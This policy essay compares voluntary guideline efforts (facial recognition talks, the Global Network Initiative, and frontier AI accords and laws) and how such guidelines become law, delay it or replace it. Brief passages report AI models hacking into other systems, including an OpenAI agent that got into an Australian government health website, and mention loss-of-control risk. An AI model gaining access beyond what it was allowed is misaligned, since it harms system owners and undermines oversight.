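In the United States, the government convened the talks on facial recognition. In a February 2012 privacy framework, the White House directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to oversee codes of conduct for particular kinds of business, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *NTIA Releases Facial Recognition Technology Best Practices* (2016). The codes would apply a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights", which Congress had not enacted. The law firm Mintz (2015) describes the planned facial recognition code as voluntary but enforceable. Presumably companies could choose whether to adopt it, but the Federal Trade Commission could enforce it against those that did.

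Industry representatives and privacy advocates began meeting in February 2014. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* provides agendas and drafts, including a draft with the changes marked, so outsiders can follow how the text developed.

The talks stalled over consent. The advocates thought that in many situations companies should need customers' consent to use facial recognition on them. On 16 June 2015, nine of the advocates withdrew and explained why in a joint statement published by EFF (2015). They said that after 16 months, industry participants had been unable to agree on "any concrete scenario" in which a company should need permission. The advocates had also failed to get agreement on what they considered a bare minimum, that people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies tracking them and identifying them by name.

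Three of the nine, Justin Brookman, Jeff Chester and John Simpson, had also worked in the Do Not Track group, which Brookman had co-chaired. They had already spent years negotiating with the advertising industry, which may have made them quicker to give up.

This is the advocates' account, and the trade associations may have objected more to the wording than to the idea. But another of the nine, Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, pointed out that most leading companies already turned on facial recognition only for customers who opted in, because of state laws and "good business sense". In CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, he says the industry associations took a position "less protective of privacy than the companies they represent". This is plausible, because an association also has to satisfy the members that would lose most from a strict rule.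 A convener may therefore get a stricter text by inviting companies instead of their associations.

The NTIA said it was disappointed by the walkout but would continue with whoever wanted to attend, according to Government Executive's *Groups Boycott Administration's Facial Recognition Talk* (2015). On 15 June 2016, those who stayed agreed on a text. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* presents it as "general guidelines" and leaves each company to decide how to apply them. It describes detailed practices as "not feasible or practical" because companies use the technology in so many ways.

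The recommendations encourage companies to be transparent about the facial data they collect and to let people control how it is shared, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Facial Recognition Guidelines Issued by NTIA and Approved by IBIA* (2016). The advocates, who had wanted people to have a say before a company identified them at all, rejected the text. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016), several of them complained that it offered "scant guidance for businesses and no real protection for individuals". The one benefit they saw was that such a weak document helped make the case for legislation, according to U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016).

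The advocates withheld their endorsement from the guidelines by leaving, but they also gave up any influence over the wording. Staying might not have helped much, since 16 months of talks hadn't produced agreement on a single case where consent should be required. The NTIA did at least post the critics' statements on the same web page as the trade associations', so readers of the guidelines there can also find the objections.

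### The Global Network Initiative

In 2006, trust between internet companies and human rights groups was at an all-time low, according to EFF (2013). Yahoo had given the Chinese government data about the journalist Shi Tao, which led to his arrest and conviction, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. Companies, rights groups, academics and investors then negotiated privately for many months before founding the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008.

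GNI's principles commit companies to protect users' freedom of expression and privacy, especially when a government demands that they remove content or hand over data. For example, a company might check that a demand is lawful and ask the government to narrow it. At Verizon, specialist human rights lawyers must review high-risk demands, according to *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026).

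GNI also has independent assessors examine each member company every two to three years, reviewing its procedures and a selection of cases. GNI's board, which includes people from outside the companies, then decides whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to apply the principles and is improving over time, according to GNI's *The Assessment Toolkit* (2025). A company with a poor record could therefore pass if it was sincerely trying and getting better.

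The 2021 and 2022 assessments covered 11 companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Assessors conducted 114 interviews and examined 88 cases, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). The board found that all 11 companies were making good-faith efforts, so the result doesn't help a user choose between them.

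Much of the evidence stays confidential. The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Reports* explains that the public reports combine cases and leave some anonymous so that companies can keep resisting excessive government demands. This concern is reasonable, because publishing a legal argument that persuaded a government to drop a demand might help it word the next one differently. But secrecy can also hide cases where a company gave in too easily.

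The public learns more about how companies organise this work. After the 2025 assessments, for instance, GNI recommended that Zoom create a dedicated human rights function under a senior director, and that the African telecoms company MTN simplify its human rights handbook for non-specialist staff. Readers can check whether the companies followed this advice, at least if the next report returns to it.

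EFF, a GNI member from the start, resigned on 10 October 2013, after leaked documents revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Companies could not legally discuss the secret orders they had received, even in GNI's confidential meetings. EFF therefore felt unable to sign joint statements that relied on what companies told it about the security of their products. It also doubted that any audit, "no matter how independent", would uncover weaknesses that governments had secretly created.

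EFF credited GNI with helping to make companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, and noted that many had begun publishing reports on government demands. It also promised to keep working with GNI from outside. Unlike the advocates who left the facial recognition talks, EFF didn't accuse the companies of refusing to compromise.

Two other members left in 2016. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights had spent a year urging GNI to become stronger, as it explains in *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016). In *HRIC Resigns Global Network Initiative Membership* (2016), Human Rights in China, a founding member, stressed the need for meaningful compliance and rigorous accountability.

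GNI has nevertheless grown. In 2013 EFF named seven member companies, and by the end of 2025 GNI had 125 members of all kinds, according to *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026). GNI is now in its fifth round of company assessments. Six companies, including Google, Meta and the Wikimedia Foundation, completed theirs in 2025, and GNI will report on the 2026 assessments next year. It has also opened the reviews to more of its members. Its chair says that drastic budget cuts have hurt civil society and academia, which could make it harder for members from those groups to question the companies, as they are supposed to do.

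Money could also affect GNI itself. In 2024 it began testing a service in which companies pay it to arrange consultations with outside groups, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The service may bring companies into contact with people they would otherwise ignore, but it also gives GNI more income to lose if a company is unhappy with its assessment.

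### Whether secrecy explains the difference

The Do Not Track and facial recognition talks were largely public and failed to win the support they needed. GNI grew out of private talks and lasted. The three efforts also differed in other ways.

| | Do Not Track | Facial recognition talks | GNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Public proceedings | Public agendas and drafts | Private founding talks; partly confidential assessments |
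| What companies would give up | Much of the data behind targeted advertising | Freedom to identify people without asking | Some freedom to satisfy governments quietly |
| Outside pressure | EU privacy law, which allowed other ways to comply | White House framework; state laws | Public anger over conduct in China |
| Standing organisation | W3C, with a temporary working group | None for the participants | GNI itself |
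| Result | Closed in 2019 with little adoption | General guidelines that privacy groups rejected | Still assessing companies |

Secrecy probably helped GNI. EFF describes confidential discussions in which companies were expected to be frank about the limits they faced, and rights groups were expected to share the dangers facing vulnerable people. Making those discussions public might put an activist in an authoritarian country at risk. In open talks, a trade association also has to defend any concession it makes to every member that reads the minutes.

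However, private talks that fail often leave no public record, so the talks we know about are more likely to have succeeded. Lasting is also a low standard for success, since GNI's reports show that companies have created procedures but not how many users these have protected. And although governments imposed the secrecy that led EFF to leave, its departure shows that confidential cooperation depends on members being able to tell one another the truth.

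The cost to the companies' business seems at least as good an explanation. Do Not Track would have restricted data that advertising companies sell or use to sell advertisements. A consent rule for facial recognition would have limited products that companies hadn't yet built. GNI mostly asks companies to resist demands from governments, and a company can do that without giving up the data it collects for its own purposes. Resisting can still be expensive if a government shuts the company out of its market, but companies and rights groups at least partly want the same thing.

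The threat of regulation helps explain the facial recognition talks. *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015) called the process inherently flawed because companies had no incentive to accept limits on their current or future business. Bedoya's remark about state laws also suggests that laws had changed companies' behaviour more than the talks had.

The threat of regulation explains less about Do Not Track. In its last years, the group tried to show that the signal could help websites manage the consent that EU privacy law required. But the advertising industry had its own consent framework, so it could try to comply without W3C's signal. A threat of regulation therefore doesn't make companies adopt a particular guideline if a cheaper option might satisfy the regulator.

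The number of parties may also matter. Do Not Track needed browser makers, websites and advertising networks to act together, and most of the websites had never taken part in the talks. A GNI member can improve how it handles government demands even if no other company does. GNI also started with few companies and added more once it had working procedures. But a small group isn't enough, since the facial recognition talks involved far fewer parties than Do Not Track and still broke down.

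W3C had existed for years before it took on Do Not Track and still exists, so a standing organisation is not enough either. GNI had a lasting group devoted to one problem, with enough rights groups that it could lose several and continue. When nine advocates left the facial recognition talks, none of the privacy advocates who had taken part from the beginning remained.

These three cases can't show which explanation is right, because GNI differed from the other two in its secrecy, its cost to companies and its structure all at once. Closed talks about an expensive limit, or open talks about a cheap one, would be more informative. Participants in the closed Stanford and Anthropic workshop on chatbot companions discussed potentially expensive limits, but the promised guidelines haven't yet appeared, and one unfinished case adds little evidence.

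If cost matters most, AI companies and rights groups should agree more easily on how to handle police demands for users' conversations than on how long teenagers may chat with AI. This should hold whether or not outsiders can listen to their meetings.

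## How voluntary guidelines become law, delay it or replace it

A voluntary guideline can matter more to officials than to the companies it addresses. Officials may copy it into binding rules, much as the US National Institutes of Health made the Asilomar recommendations conditions for research funding in 1976. They may also cite it as a reason not to legislate, or leave the subject to a permanent industry-run body. By the end of 2026, AI had a good example of guidelines becoming law, a plausible example of guidelines delaying legislation, and an unfinished plan for replacing it.

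### California's chatbot law came before the workshop

The Stanford and Anthropic workshop on chatbot companions only partly counts as a meeting held before regulation. California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, in January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, the workshop took place in November, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Stanford had promised its guidelines for early 2026, when the law would already apply. Partnership on AI held its suicide-prevention workshop two months after the law took effect.

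SB 243 requires the operator of a companion chatbot to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, the chatbot must refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

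The workshop couldn't have influenced any of this, but the law left much of the workshop's agenda open:

- The break reminders are only for minors, and the law has no equivalent limit on how dependent an adult may become.
- Operators must take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from minors and to stop chatbots from telling them to engage in sexual conduct. A chatbot could still play a teenager's boyfriend if it avoided both.
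- The duties to minors depend on what the operator knows about a user's age, and the law doesn't require operators to find out.
- A chatbot must refer a suicidal user to a crisis service, but the law doesn't settle whether it should then keep talking to her, which is the question that divided the companies' policies in early 2026.

From July 2027, operators must also report to the state how often they referred users to crisis services and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. The law doesn't name any methods, so a workshop that developed a good one could still influence how companies comply.

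The companion workshop came before regulation of adult dependence, but after California had set requirements for crisis lines. A guideline that told companies to show a crisis line would have added almost nothing to those requirements.

### How safety frameworks became legal duties

Frontier developers' safety frameworks are the clearest case of lawmakers adopting company practice. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out on 10 July 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025.

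| Text | What a developer must do | Who decides what the framework contains | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk | The developer | None |
| EU code, July 2025 | Write a framework, send it to the EU's AI Office and follow it | The code sets much of it | Voluntary, but one way to meet duties under the AI Act |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Publish a framework and follow it | The developer, who must cover a list of topics | State law, with fines |

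SB 53 explicitly borrows from voluntary practice. In its findings, the legislature describes publishing a framework as a best practice that major developers had already established, but adds that not every developer reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their frameworks must explain, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, use outside evaluators and protect model weights.

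SB 53 mostly makes companies' promises binding without making them stricter. Suppose one developer promises to stop training any model that could help design a pathogen, while its rival promises to "consider appropriate measures". The first developer could break the law much more easily because its promise is more specific. A developer can also weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to do so unnoticed.

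Academics influenced SB 53 through a group that Governor Newsom set up. After he vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024, he asked for recommendations from experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They published their report in June 2025, and the legislature drew on it for SB 53. Few workshops can count on having both a governor's request for advice and a bill to apply it to.

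Experts with an official mandate also wrote the EU code. The AI Act called for a code, and the AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups that drafted it. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments registered to take part. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, collected written comments and held meetings, including separate workshops for the companies that make the models. They wrote the final text themselves. Participants didn't vote, so a small group of companies couldn't block a passage, as it could have at the 2017 Asilomar conference.

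This independence had some effect on the code's content. The code requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Three months before the code came out, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its own framework tracks. The code also generally expects outside evaluators to test these models. Companies still had a lot of influence over the text, and they could refuse to sign it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act still applies to both, and a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

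### Adoption that did not last

A government can also adopt a voluntary practice and then drop it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI built on voluntary commitments from 15 companies, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). When Apple signed on in July 2024, the administration called the commitments cornerstones of responsible innovation. Six months later, President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

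On 2 June 2026, Trump partly returned to the idea by signing an order that includes a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes participation as voluntary. Within three years, federal policy had gone from voluntary commitments to an order with some compulsory reporting and back to a voluntary scheme. A president acting alone can revoke an executive order, whereas repealing SB 53 would take a vote of California's legislature. Advocates who want a guideline to last should therefore prefer a statute, even though one is much harder to pass.

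### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, a year to the day after Newsom signed SB 53, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* sets out its four steps. Each company is to:

1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that hack into other systems;
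2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

If a company decides to check for hacking attempts once a month, an outside auditor can confirm that it does so, but the third step doesn't require the auditor to judge whether monthly checks are enough.

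The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. These meetings would resemble the convenings described earlier, except that the Accord doesn't provide for academics, clinicians or critics to attend. Competition law, the basis of the class action over the alleged slowdown, would limit what the companies could agree there.

The Accord initially had no deadlines. Trump said that about ten people would watch over it, and the White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies and announced deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards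 for those controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The dates make the Accord easier to check than most voluntary commitments, because a journalist can ask each company on 1 January for the name of its auditor. But the companies don't need to have minimum standards until a month after they hire the auditors, so some auditors may begin before the standards are settled. A company could also meet every deadline with standards too weak to reveal many problems.

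### Reasons for and against the Accord

Supporters like the Accord's flexibility. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government, argues that audits may expose weak procedures before anyone is hurt, and that companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If something goes wrong, a court could use the audits to tell recklessness from an accident. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the Accord tries to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) also quotes his colleague Robin Jia, a computer scientist, who objects to putting "so much faith in self-policing". Jia points to the recent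 hacking incidents and expects worse consequences as models improve.

Other critics consider the wording too vague. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the harm to Americans requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. The Accord does little to end the race, since each company can take all four steps and still release models as fast as it likes.

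People also disagree about whether anyone can enforce the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Cato suggests that the FTC could act against a company that breaks a public promise. That is possible under the deception rules, but when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, not the FTC.

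Despite its support, Cato has doubts. The Accord doesn't define "robust" controls, so the companies don't know what would satisfy the government or what it could do to them if they fell short. The government can already be heavy-handed without a law written for AI. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned them off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026). A clear statute might protect companies from arbitrary government decisions as well as protecting the public.

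The Accord could also gain legal force through the courts. As Cato points out, a judge might treat its four steps as the standard of care for any responsible developer, including one that never signed. That would take a suitable lawsuit and probably several years. In the meantime, a new developer could ignore the steps. Smaller companies that want to follow them have had no say in choosing them.

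### Whether the Accord delays legislation

The signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law eventually, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord a start. If Congress later wants a law on audits, it will have a short text that the largest developers have already accepted, and perhaps some experience of how it works. On this view, the Accord is an early draft of legislation, as the safety frameworks were for SB 53.

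But opponents can also cite the Accord as evidence that legislation is unnecessary. Trump promised never to stifle the technology, and later that day said he saw "tremendous self-policing" by the companies. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that this argument could work politically, especially if the whole industry seems to have joined. Voters may get that impression because six of the best-known AI companies signed the Accord, although Microsoft, Amazon and most smaller developers did not.

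It is harder to show that the Accord has delayed a particular law. Congress was already at an impasse when the companies signed, and Trump already opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", and neither reason depends on the Accord. Some members of Congress have proposed bills with audits similar to those in the Accord, but Congress does not appear to have passed a general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. The evidence of delay would be stronger if a legislator who had supported one of these bills later cited the Accord as a reason to wait.

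When a law is this unlikely, the economic models predict a commitment that requires little change from companies. According to NPR, some of the Accord's measures are things they already do or had already promised. Any legal threat came more from the states. Congress has tried before to override state AI laws, according to Duball. If it tried again and succeeded without passing federal rules, the Accord could replace laws such as SB 53 instead of filling a gap in the law.

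### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning a standing body that would do some of a regulator's work. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. The three companies privately discussed a standards body before Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination in an essay on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

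*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned body that would set standards for testing AI models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines the firms and can fine or expel them. Nobody has yet explained how the AI body would enforce its standards.

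FINRA's strength comes largely from the law behind it. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, so a firm that dislikes a rule can't leave and keep trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. Stan reports that the AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the three companies as now proceeding without the government.

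The planned authority would lack the most important part of the nuclear industry's INPO model, a regulator behind it. A developer that failed a test could resign, and one that expected to fail might never join. Customers, insurers or a later law could make membership valuable, but the authority would have to earn that. Stavros Gadinis makes a reasonable case for keeping the White House out of it in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, not a regulator that the president controls. But a body that depends on three companies for its money and founding rules would have trouble being independent of those companies.

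Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with those labs, so Gomez has an interest in saying this, but the concern is realistic. If certification costs $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of it on certification, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend 2.5%.

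The founders could address much of this by giving smaller developers, academics and consumer groups real votes on the board, and by applying the costly tests only to the most capable models. Otherwise, an audit might not be independent of the industry, even if it was independent of the company examined. The Accord lets companies choose their own auditors, and the authority would certify auditors under rules that the same companies helped to write and fund.

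As of early December 2026, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI still appears to be a plan. In September, people familiar with it told The Information that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, and that its name was tentative. An online aggregator has since claimed that it formally launched, but the companies do not appear to have announced a launch.

### Promises in Paris and a planned law in Australia

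On 9 November 2026, seven companies signed a text on AI security at a remote meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France had convened with other governments. The seven include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Libnanews (2026). Developers commit to disclosing known risks and planning how to interrupt their models. The text also calls for evaluations that cover malicious use and loss of control, and for a public directory of the less sensitive results.

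The French announcement includes no timetable or penalties. The directory is the most promising part, because outsiders could see which companies had contributed to it. Mistral's signature is also notable, because the company had published no safety framework by December 2025 despite promising one at Seoul. That record is a reason to wait for the evaluations before giving any signatory much credit.

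The next day, the Australian government announced that it would make similar duties compulsory. Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet published a draft bill, announced a starting date or defined which models the duties would cover.

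Companies' voluntary frameworks had made such a law easier to design, but an accident had more influence on its timing. On the day of the announcement, the government also released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website. It called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. OpenAI had published a safety framework almost three years earlier.
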